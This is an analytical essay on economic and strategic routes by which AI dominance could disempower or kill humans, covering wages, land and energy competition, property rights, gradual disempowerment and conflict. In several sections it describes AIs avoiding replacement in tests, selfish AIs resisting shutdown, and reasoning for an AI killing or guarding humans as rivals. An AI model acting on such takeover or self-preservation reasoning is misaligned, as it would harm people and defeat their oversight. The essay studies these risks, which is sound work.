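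Industry could move into space before it ruined Earth, and Drescher thinks heat would eventually push an AI to do this anyway. In space, it could keep adding radiators as its power use grew. The move could happen before industry had doubled many times. Lifting a million tonnes of machinery out of Earth's gravity takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ joules. Even if rockets wasted 99% of their energy, the launches would use about 1% of the energy the world economy uses in a year.

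But being able to leave early wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to stop building on Earth. A move to space would protect people only if the swarm didn't block Earth's sunlight.

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, allows that the AIs in charge might not care about fast growth or might dislike change, but he doesn't think this would improve people's chances of survival much. Humans could still die as a side effect of whatever the AIs did instead. If several AIs held power, a few that wanted to expand would be enough to start the growth, unless the others agreed to stop them or fought them.

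## The view that humans would be priced out of what they need to live

Solar panels could displace farming, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, through ordinary land rental. When a landowner rents a field to a solar operator who outbids the tenant farmer, food becomes slightly more expensive. If wages fell at the same time, people could end up unable to buy food even though nobody had broken a law or attacked them.

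Many economists doubt that wages would fall that far. Their best argument is comparative advantage.

### Hotdogs and buns

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its trading partner does. The economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to show that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything. Applied to AI, the idea suggests that people would always have some work worth paying for.

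Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion, but he gives a clear example of the theorem in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. In Freedonia, it takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. In Sylvania, each of these jobs takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50.

Freedonia takes 36 minutes to make a hotdog, in which time it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania takes an hour, in which time it could make only 1.5 buns. Sylvania is slower at both jobs, but it should concentrate on hotdogs because it gives up fewer buns for each one. Suppose Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, while Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each country ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, the same as before, but with less work, since Freedonia has worked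 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

The swap works however far ahead Freedonia is. If its workers became a thousand times faster at both jobs, they would still give up 2.25 buns for each hotdog they made, and the same swap would still save Sylvania five hours. So human work would not become worthless just because AI was better at everything.

But the theorem only compares trading with not trading. If trade stopped, Sylvania could still feed itself in 50 hours, because it has its own fields and kitchens. A worker who owns nothing couldn't. For her, the theorem only means that a job pays more than no job, and the pay could still be less than her subsistence cost, the price of the food, land, energy and shelter that keep one person alive. Yudkowsky writes, "It's not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on." He adds that Europeans who reached the Americas could not always gain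 more by trading with the inhabitants than by taking their land.

### A field that earns more without its farmer

A second example, with invented prices, shows how someone could gain from trade and still starve. A woman rents a plot that grows $1,100 worth of food a year. She pays $100 in rent and needs the other $1,000 to stay alive. A company could cover the same plot with solar panels and computers and produce $110,000 worth of computing a year. The equipment and its upkeep would cost $90,000 a year, so the company could pay up to $20,000 a year for the land. If several companies want the plot, its rent will rise towards $20,000.

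The farmer can't pay, so she looks for a job. If robots can do any work she can do, at a cost of $500 a year, no employer has reason to offer her more. She still has a comparative advantage in something, perhaps wiping dust off the panels, and both she and the company gain if she does it for slightly less than $500. But she needed about twice that to live on before the company arrived.

Food would also cost more by then. If companies were bidding for all farmland in this way, and better farm machinery let each plot feed ten people, the rent alone would add $2,000 to each person's yearly food bill.

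People would be priced out of food this way only if the land were used to produce something else, since a hundredfold wheat harvest would make bread very cheap. The farmer goes hungry because whoever buys the computing can pay more for the use of the field she farms than hungry people can. If she had owned the field, though, the same change would have made her rich, because she could have rented it out for $20,000 a year and bought her food from someone else.

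*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2026) gives two examples of markets moving resources away from local people in this way. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

### What happens to wages when workers can be copied

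The robot's $500 price was only an assumption, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that copying workers would push wages very low. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", software versions of human brains that can think, work and copy themselves.

An upload works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to lend her the money to make a copy of herself, which the copy would repay from its own earnings. If lawyers earn well, the copy could pay off the debt and still have a life worth living, so the lawyer agrees. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until pay has fallen to the least she would want a copy to live on. If even one lawyer is willing to do this, the others have to match her price, and many of them lose their jobs to her copies.

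A company that owns an ordinary trained AI system would not have to persuade a worker to be copied. It has a reason to run another copy whenever the copy would earn more than its computer costs. Hanson's later work, as quoted by Econlib, puts the resulting wage near the full cost of the hardware that runs a copied mind.

Machines have replaced human workers for two centuries, yet average wages rose. Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* accounts for both this rise and a future fall. Jobs in the model complement one another, so doing one job better makes the others more valuable. While machines do only some of the jobs, better machines raise the value of the rest, and wages rise with the economy. Once it pays to build machines that can replace people completely, no employer will pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs, so wages fall as fast as the price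 of computers.

Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. By his figures, the economy would then grow 45% a year instead of 4.3%, doubling every 18 months instead of every 16 years, while wages would halve every two years. At that rate, someone earning thirty times what they need to live would earn only just enough to live on after about ten years, even though the economy would be roughly a hundred times larger.

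Later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson compared jobs to a landscape with a rising sea that covers the jobs machines do best. When it covered car assembly in the 1920s, pay rose for machinists and car designers and fell for saddle makers. He expects trouble if the sea reaches a wide plateau, where a small improvement in machines would cover most of the remaining jobs at once. If he is right, the long rise in wages is weak evidence about what happens when machines can do every job.

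His model has an exception. Some customers may want a human waiter or nurse even when a machine is just as good. If they kept spending 5% of all income on services that only people could provide, human wages would rise with the economy again. This would help a great deal if people held most of the wealth, but much less if AIs did, because an AI has no obvious reason to prefer human workers.

### Competition for land and energy

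If copying drives pay down to what it costs to keep a machine running, people's wages depend on how machine upkeep compares with their own. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines alike. Both supply labour, both use up resources to keep going, and both increase in number when they have more than they need. In his simplest example, total output is

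*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−α).

*T* stands for resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy. *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are how much work each one does, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the fixed resources matter.

If machines multiply until the last one only just earns its upkeep, *s*ₘ, a unit of work pays *s*ₘ/*A*ₘ, where *A*ₘ is the amount of work a machine does. A person who does *A*ₕ units of work earns *A*ₕ times that. This wage covers the person's own upkeep, *s*ₕ, only if *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ is at least *A*ₘ/*s*ₘ, which means that people must get at least as much work done per unit of upkeep as machines do. If a machine did the work of ten people and used twice the resources one person needs, a person would earn a fifth of subsistence.

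Korinek's title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth would keep pushing wages down to bare subsistence. When all workers are human, wages can't stay below that level for long, because hunger shrinks the workforce and the survivors can demand more. Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI workers would remove this floor, because they could keep multiplying at a wage no human could live on.

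Korinek concludes that if machines keep improving, both the value of human labour and the number of humans tend towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Humans keep ownership of everything, including the machines.
2. AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
3. AIs can't do without human labour for something essential to them.

The second condition looks unlikely to hold for any AI economy that uses solar power, since panels and crops need the same sunlight. The third holds only until robots can run the mines and chip factories. Whether people could afford what they need would therefore depend mostly on ownership. Even without famine, the human population would shrink if people couldn't afford the space and food to raise children.

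Korinek also rejects the common reassurance that an economy always needs human customers. In his model, machines can produce entirely for other machines. Companies already sell each other goods that households don't buy, such as steel and cranes, although demand for those goods still depends partly on what households want.

### How far and how soon wages might fall

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett estimates about a 1 in 3 chance that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. His argument starts from diminishing returns. Another worker in a crowded workshop contributes less than the first one did, and AGI, which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every job, would add an enormous number of workers.

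His formula has the same form as Korinek's but separates labour (*L*), capital such as machines and roads (*K*), and land (*W*). With exponents chosen for illustration, it is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1,

where *A* is the level of technology. A worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If the workforce doubles and nothing else changes, that wage falls by 24%. If capital doubles too, it falls by only 7%, because land is then the only thing in short supply.

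A wage thirty times subsistence would fall to subsistence after about 12 doublings of the workforce alone, but only after about 49 doublings of workforce and capital together. In the second case, technology would have to improve by only about 7% per doubling to cancel the effect of scarce land completely. Wages would collapse rapidly only if AI workers multiplied much faster than the buildings, roads and tools they work with. Barnett thinks this could happen, since the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling America's railways would be a monumental task. But he calls this short-run argument imprecise, because AIs could also build infrastructure faster and speed up invention.

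His argument is stronger over the long run. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so invention can't overcome scarcity for ever. But that is little help in predicting the next 20 years. The 1-in-3 estimate depends much more on his judgement of how fast everything else would grow.

The formula may also understate the danger, because it measures wages in goods of all kinds, while people need food in particular. If machines spread over farmland, a wage could buy more computing every year but less food. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are, so theory alone doesn't show which would happen.

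### The case that human work would stay well paid

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs, as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. The main limit he proposes is computing power, which AI needs and human workers don't.

In his example, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. But the computing power that runs the AI doctor could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in the same hour. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient. If AI has made everyone else rich, the patient may pay the doctor very well.

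The usual objection is that computing will become so cheap that AI can do both jobs. Smith replies that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so giving it a minor job would always mean giving up something better. He is right that society would always give something up, but its value might be tiny. Once AI also works in medicine, a human doctor who does a fifth as much per hour as the AI can charge at most a fifth of the price of hiring the computing power. She can earn up to $200 an hour if that price is $1,000 an hour, but only 20 cents if it is $1. As long as companies can build more chips, competition pushes the hire price towards the cost of making and running them.

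Smith doubts that chips will become so plentiful. He cites Rock's law, by which the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't risen as fast, so he infers that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. But newer factories produce far more computing than old ones, so a more expensive factory doesn't mean more expensive computing. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

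The evidence on quantity supports his view more, for now. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models. Working day and night, those agents would put in as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks, compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion. With efficient open models, however, the same hardware could run billions of agents.

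Smith and Barnett disagree about what would limit the number of AI workers. If the limit is something people don't need, such as room in chip factories, human work keeps its value. If the limit is energy or land, the AIs' owners will bid for the same things people need to live. Smith accepts this, and writes that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or even food, and that it could then make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He thinks most governments would step in with limits or taxes before that happened.

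When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. The optimist and the pessimist therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Each could be right about a different period, because chips might be the main scarcity for some years, and land and energy after that. Smith also discusses a formal model in which wages hold up while a few tasks still need people, then drop suddenly when machines take over the last one. If the economy behaved like that, good wages would be little evidence that a fall was far off.

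### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that didn't save them. For a long time, new technology made them more useful. Hanson notes that carriages complemented horses before cars replaced them.

In 1920 the United States had almost 26 million horses and mules, close to the highest number ever, and farms had about 246,000 tractors. By 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026), there were nearly 4.7 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules. By 1958 fewer than 3.4 million horses and mules were left, down 87% from 1920. The decline took longer than a horse usually lives, so owners could have caused much of it by breeding fewer foals.

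Horses could pull a plough as well as ever. Smith points out that their feed had become cheaper, while land for city stables and the time people spent looking after them had become more valuable in other uses. A horse's work was still worth something, but no longer enough to cover the cost of keeping it, much like the work of the farmer who wiped solar panels.

The most important difference between people and horses is that people can own property, so they could live on the income from it if machines replaced their labour. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan uses this difference to explain Hanson's forecast. Machines would earn only their upkeep, while humans would live far better because they would also own land, capital and a great many robots. Hanson writes that even a small part of the new wealth should let people live comfortably somewhere, though he imagines that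 most of them could not afford city rents.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's *Life after work* (2025) likewise expects full automation to make most people vastly better off even if wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. The essay appeared on the blog of Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate work and so has an interest in the conclusion.

The argument holds for people who own enough, but much less well for everyone else. The poorer half of humanity holds about 2% of the world's wealth, according to the World Inequality Report 2022, and many people own nothing that would bring in rent. If their work stopped paying, they would be in the horse's position unless relatives, charities or governments supported them.

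Unlike horses, people can at least vote for such support. But even the owners are safe only if they don't sell land they will later need, and only as long as courts and governments uphold their property rights.

### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres already compete with households, on a small scale, for some of the things people need to live. The best-measured case is electricity in the region run by PJM, a grid operator that serves about 65 million people in the eastern United States. PJM uses auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is high, and customers cover the cost through their bills. The auction for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion for the year before. The market's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the total to existing and expected data centres. That is roughly $140 per person in the region, although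 businesses pay a large part of it. In New Jersey, household electricity bills rose by 17% to 20% that June, largely because of the auction.

Not everyone puts most of the blame on data centres. Old power stations have closed, new ones have waited years for a connection, and PJM changed how it counts the power each station can reliably supply. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, with more customers sharing the fixed cost of the grid. These findings are compatible, because a new data centre can lower its neighbours' bills while the grid has spare capacity and raise them once the grid runs short.

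Data centres use a small share of America's water. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that they used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. The country's farms withdraw that much for irrigation in under four hours. A large data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry town.

The effect of ownership is clearest with land. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre, far more than a farmer could earn back by growing any crop. A farmer who owns a suitable field there can sell it and retire, while one who rents has to look for land elsewhere.

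## Whether law and property would keep a share for humans

The Loudoun County farmer who sells her field can retire only because the county's records name her as the owner and a court would make the buyer pay. If human labour became worthless, nearly everyone would have to live as she does, on savings, rent, dividends or a pension, all of which depend on someone else meeting an obligation. People who expect AI systems to meet such obligations mostly argue that it would be in the systems' own interest, because they would need secure property too.

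### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* uses the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and they would easily defeat any Alaskan resistance. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mostly because such a theft would make everyone else's property feel unsafe, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing. Russia's Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin backed away from these policies within a few years.

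AIs with property of their own would be in the same position, Assadi argues. If some of them robbed humans, the others would wonder who was next. Humans wouldn't have to be useful for this to protect them, because every owner has an interest in the rule. Even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips could earn wages and buy paperclips, and it might get more of them that way than through a revolt that could fail. (The argument assumes a change in the law to let AIs own property, which *AI Rights for Human Safety* also proposes.)

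AIs may also become obsolete, and "AI retirement" is one of the topics in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). An AI replaced by a newer, better model would have to live on its savings, like a human pensioner, so it would have reason to fear a rule that let more capable agents take property from obsolete ones.

Hanson made a similar case in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He compares a world of superior robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has no skills to sell, so she wants low prices and neighbours who won't rob her, and she needn't care much what else they value. But he adds the condition that the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, because they could repeal a separate law for humans without putting their own property at risk.

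Assadi describes three arrangements that could replace today's property rules. A single superintelligence might own everything, property might belong only to AIs that are extremely good at acting together, or AIs might respect only each other's property. The last is the hardest to rule out, because a theft alarms only people who think they resemble the victims. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokee off their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi says this hurt the United States, since other tribes stopped taking its offers seriously. But white settlers kept buying farms and building railways without fearing that they would be next, and the difference between a human and an AI would be at least as easy to see as the difference between a settler and a Cherokee.

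His best answer is that AIs will probably arrive gradually. Many kinds of AI would work alongside people in the same organisations, under laws that already protect both Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. By the time human labour became obsolete, the AIs would have built their own wealth under those laws. He thinks there is only a 5 to 10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. The clearest case he knows of profitable total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a far stronger society arrived suddenly and found no authorities to negotiate with.

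### What a 1% share would buy

If human property survived, growth could make even a small human share of the economy large. The world produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year, or roughly $14,000 per person. Ten doublings would multiply that by 1,024. If humans received 1% of the result, they would have about ten times what the world produces today, or nearly $150,000 per person a year at today's prices. The ten doublings would take about ten years at the pace Binder calculates for a fully automated economy.

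How fast the human share fell would matter as much as where it ended up. The same 1% would be a disaster if it came too early, because today it would give each person about $145 a year. It would match the world's present output only once the economy had grown a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings.

Many people could also have far less than the average. If people divided humanity's 1% share as unequally as they divide wealth now, the poorer half would get 2% of it, or about $6,000 each after ten doublings.

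Spending would shrink the share too. Suppose AIs reinvested all their income while human owners spent a tenth of theirs. Human wealth would double nine times while the economy doubled ten times, so a 1% share would fall to 0.5%. If people spent half their income, their wealth would double five times and their share would fall to about 0.03%. Rich families could easily live on a tenth of their income, but someone with a small pension could not.

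Growth wouldn't create more land. One percent of the world's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, a tenth of the area that farmers now plant with crops. If energy use on Earth also doubled ten times, waste heat could make large parts of the planet too hot to live in. People could be very rich and still have nowhere cool enough to grow food. Owning a field doesn't protect it from other people's waste heat unless the law also limits that heat.

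### How people could lose their hold without any theft

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the human share could erode even if everyone obeyed the law. They say companies, governments and cultures have served people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions have also needed people's work, so even a selfish ruler or employer has had to keep enough people alive and willing to do it. AI could end the need for human work, and people would then lose much of their power to steer these institutions.

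In the economy, the process starts when a company replaces staff with AI because its rivals are doing so. The workers lose their wages and buy less. Household spending is now about 70% of the American economy, so most companies make things that people want. As households get poorer, more companies would profit more by selling to the owners of machines. Young people expecting this would have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which would make AI even more attractive to employers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

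Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, taxes on people's incomes and wages bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, as East German forces showed in Leipzig in October 1989, when they let some 70,000 protesters march. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would depend much less on its citizens' goodwill.

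Binder compares such a government to rulers who live on oil revenue. They can ignore their people and often do, and he thinks full automation "could make every state a petrostate." He offers no data, and oil states vary. In Equatorial Guinea, one family has ruled since independence, and much of the population is still poor. Qatar's citizens get generous benefits but have little say in how the country is run. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and is still one. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a lot, which is a reason to set rules early. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

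It is less obvious how AI could make culture harmful to people. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person. A belief that killed everyone who held it would die out with them, which has limited how harmful a belief can become. If AIs wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

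An early example of a behaviour pattern spreading between AI models is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but the pattern spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

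Each of these losses could also speed up the others. If people lost their wages, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could eat, but they would now depend on the government for money instead of funding it, and it could threaten to stop the payments. AI companies could spend part of their profits on advertising and on lobbying against the tax, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect cigarettes. People who got most of their news and companionship from AI might find it harder to organise against these changes.

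*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is a weakness because mass unemployment would hurt people while they could still vote and while governments still relied on taxing their wages. Angry voters might then stop the process. But Kulveit and colleagues, like Binder, expect competition between countries to make stopping hard.

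### Whether competition selects for acquisitive AIs

Competition might also change the AIs themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution doesn't require living things. It requires only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

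AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models from the code and data of old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks thinks selection will favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that spread themselves at others' expense, whatever their intentions. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. An AI that gathers money and influence can do more for its owner, and one that a company can't easily switch off will tend to keep running.

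But the three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks himself notes that web browsers meet them, and browsers did not become selfish when Google Chrome beat Internet Explorer. When the conditions hold, some trait will spread, but which one depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders also select, and most breeds are fairly gentle because breeders don't want dogs that bite.

Suppose 50 of 100 AIs are acquisitive and the rest are modest, and each acquisitive AI leaves 1.05 copies for every copy a modest one leaves. After one generation, the acquisitive share rises from 50% to 51.2%. If developers catch 3% of the acquisitive copies and retrain them to be modest, the share falls to 49.7% instead. So a small amount of correction can outweigh a small advantage in copying, as long as developers can recognise the trait and want to remove it.

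Hendrycks doubts that developers will keep wanting to control their AIs, and says they have already given up a good deal of control for better performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, while later systems learned for themselves in ways their makers don't fully understand. He also expects AIs to design other AIs eventually, possibly with many generations in a day, which would leave people little time to correct anything. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition. Until AIs do most of the choosing about which AIs to use, his argument seems to be more a reason to watch what customers reward than to expect selfish AIs whatever people do.

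### Firms that trade only with one another

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a possible result of such competition. Software becomes able to manage staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and power start to trade mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster than companies run by people. Robots replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous payoffs. Critch calls the result a production web, a group of companies that can keep operating without anything from outside the group.

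For a while people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. The companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on them too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch tells the story three ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate to avoid being left behind. Countries with strict rules then either relax them or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more cheaply doesn't depend on who yields to it first, and making one company's AI safe wouldn't stop it.

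Critch's story is weakest on what happens to the shareholders. A fully automated steel company still has owners, and if its AI obeyed them, they could ask for dividends or clean water instead of another steelworks. Critch answers that the companies' real objectives are contained in networks that nobody fully understands, and that their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. The story therefore depends on AIs that don't quite do what their owners want, or on owners who don't use their votes.

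Owners might also lose control less noticeably, by selling their shares. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, has paid no dividend since 1967, and its shareholders have been content because they can sell shares when they need money. If AIs bought some of those shares, each purchase would slightly reduce human ownership of the company.

### People who lived on what they owned

Minorities have kept their wealth without holding power. In South Africa, white people negotiated protection for property in the new constitution while a white government was still in office, and after 1994 they kept most of the commercial farmland. But the new government wanted their skills and foreign investment, and an AI economy wouldn't need skills or investment from humans. The protection also changed in January 2025, when the president signed a law that allows the state to take property without compensation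 in some circumstances.

In 1972 Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asians, who ran much of the country's trade, and gave many of their businesses to soldiers and friends. The economy suffered badly, as Assadi's argument predicts. Amin did it anyway, so people may commit a theft even when it would be costly. People can also lose their position without any theft. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to factory owners during the industrial revolution, although they had started far stronger. Many of their descendants still own large estates, so these families kept their livelihoods even though they lost much of their influence.

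Pensioners are a more hopeful example, because hundreds of millions of them live well without working. But the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Even so, Greece cut its pensions repeatedly after 2010, when the government ran out of money. An AI will never become an old human, and fear of its own obsolescence would give it a weaker reason to support humans than family ties give workers to support pensioners.

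Humans write the laws today, so they could set lasting rules before losing the power to do so. They could give everyone an unsellable stake in AI companies, or limit industry's use of farmland and heat. Alaska has tried something like the first idea, paying every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. Since 2016, its politicians have paid less than the legal formula would give because the state needed the money for other things. If voters can't fully protect such a payment from a government they elect, people with less influence would probably find it harder. A comment under *Give AIs a stake in the future* predicts that AIs would go to court to challenge a "shadow tax" for human retirees, and that they might just persuade people to give up control.

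### Signs that the human share was shrinking

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking wages as a share of the economy, the money that AIs spend without supervision, and the proportion of major business decisions that AIs make. For politics, they suggest measuring how complicated laws have become and whether voting still changes what governments do. In the United States, wages have stayed near 60% of output for over a century, so a steep and lasting fall would stand out.

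A fall in wages wouldn't by itself show that humans were losing their share, because wages would also fall if people gave up work to live on dividends. It would be more worrying if households were also selling more land and shares than they bought, or if governments came to rely on taxing AI companies while spending less on people. The clearest warning would be if no government could pass or enforce a popular law that would cost those companies a lot of money.

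### Whether this route ends in death

Humans could lose their economic and political influence without anyone dying, but Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that machines could use. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humans would gradually hand over control of the Earth in a way that led to their extinction. He thought the last deaths would most likely come between 2040 and 2050. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and the production web scenario illustrates how this could happen without showing that it is likely.

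There is better evidence that AI could disempower people than that it could kill them. Property law could keep people rich for a long time even if machines ran nearly everything. But the deaths in Critch's story come from the loss of farmland, water and air, and wealth protects those only while someone enforces limits on industry. People with no say over their government can live comfortably for decades, as Qatar's citizens have, but they couldn't make the government shut down power stations if the summers became too hot to survive.

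## The view that an AI would attack humans as rivals

An AI might kill people because they could threaten it, even if it had no use for anything they owned. People who had lost control of the economy could still cut a power line or help a rival AI. As long as they had chips and engineers, they could also build another superintelligence.

Soares thinks the possibility of people building another superintelligence would be reason enough for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he grants that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but says the next one people built could be a real problem for the first. The first AI could secure everything it owned against this unknown newcomer, or watch people closely enough to stop them building it. Soares expects killing them to be easier than either, because people being watched would keep looking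 for ways to evade surveillance.

He adds that the AI might do this before it could replace people with something more useful. But at that stage it would still need people to run power stations and chip factories, which would be a reason to wait even if it feared them as rivals. Waiting would also be risky, because AI companies usually start work on the next model as soon as they release one. An AI whose goals its developers disliked might have only months before they replaced it, and some current models have tried to avoid replacement in tests.

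### Guarding people instead of killing them

Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, replied under Soares's post that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. He thought the guards would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

At 2,500 kilocalories a day each, the world's 8.3 billion people use about 1 terawatt. If the guards used the same amount, they would take about three parts in a thousand trillion of the power available to an AI that had enclosed the Sun, but between 5 and 6% of the power available to one that had just taken over today's 18-terawatt economy. The guards would probably use more than this at that early stage, because one top AI chip now draws roughly 1,000 watts, about eight times as much as a person. That much power would matter to an AI still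 fighting for control.

Even if guarding against people took very few resources, an AI that gave human lives no weight would choose it over killing them only if killing took more. Shulman's reply shows that a little concern for people would be enough to stop an AI from killing them as rivals, but it doesn't show that a completely indifferent AI would spare anyone.

The AI might not have to guard everyone, though, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. The AI could take over their factories and collect the existing chips, much as the Allies disarmed Germany and Japan after 1945 without killing everyone there. People would then be disempowered but alive. This approach would work less well if researchers found a way to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, since anyone with a roomful of laptops might then be a threat.

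### How the motive changes as an AI gets stronger

Christiano thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but a much stronger one would hardly need to. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote far less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

An AI would have the strongest motive to attack humans if it were only somewhat stronger than they are, because it would have a fair chance of winning now and could lose everything if people built a rival or switched it off. A much weaker AI might have good reason to fear people, but it would lose if it attacked them. An AI far ahead of humanity would have almost nothing to fear from people, though it would win if it attacked.

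People would not necessarily become safer as an AI's lead grew. An AI that no longer feared people would have one less reason to kill them, but it would also have lost one of its main reasons not to take their farmland or sunlight.

### When several AIs fight each other

People could also die in a war between powerful AIs, which Christiano called the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. To win, each AI might have to grow as fast as possible or seize resources from humans. He argues that growing a couple of days faster would bring AI society as a whole hardly any extra resources in the long run, but a single AI that got a couple of days ahead of its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything.

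An AI in this position might take resources that people need even if it preferred them to live. Suppose it could either leave a city its electricity or use the power to make weapons. If it left the city its electricity while its rival made weapons, it might lose the war, and the winner would then decide what happened to the people it had spared.

British officials did something similar in Bengal in 1942. They feared a Japanese invasion, so they removed rice from coastal districts and took or destroyed tens of thousands of boats that people used for fishing and carrying food. They meant to deprive the Japanese army, not to harm Bengalis. Historians still argue about how much the policy contributed to the famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people.

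The advantage of a few days' lead depends on how fast industry is growing. If output doubled every year, an AI that was three days ahead would have only 0.6% more output than its rival. If output doubled every ten days, the fastest rate Binder calculates for energy supply, it would have 23% more. A few days therefore seem decisive only if growth is close to that rate or the two sides are so evenly matched that a tiny advantage settles the war. With slower growth, an AI might need to save months before it gained much by ruining the human habitat.

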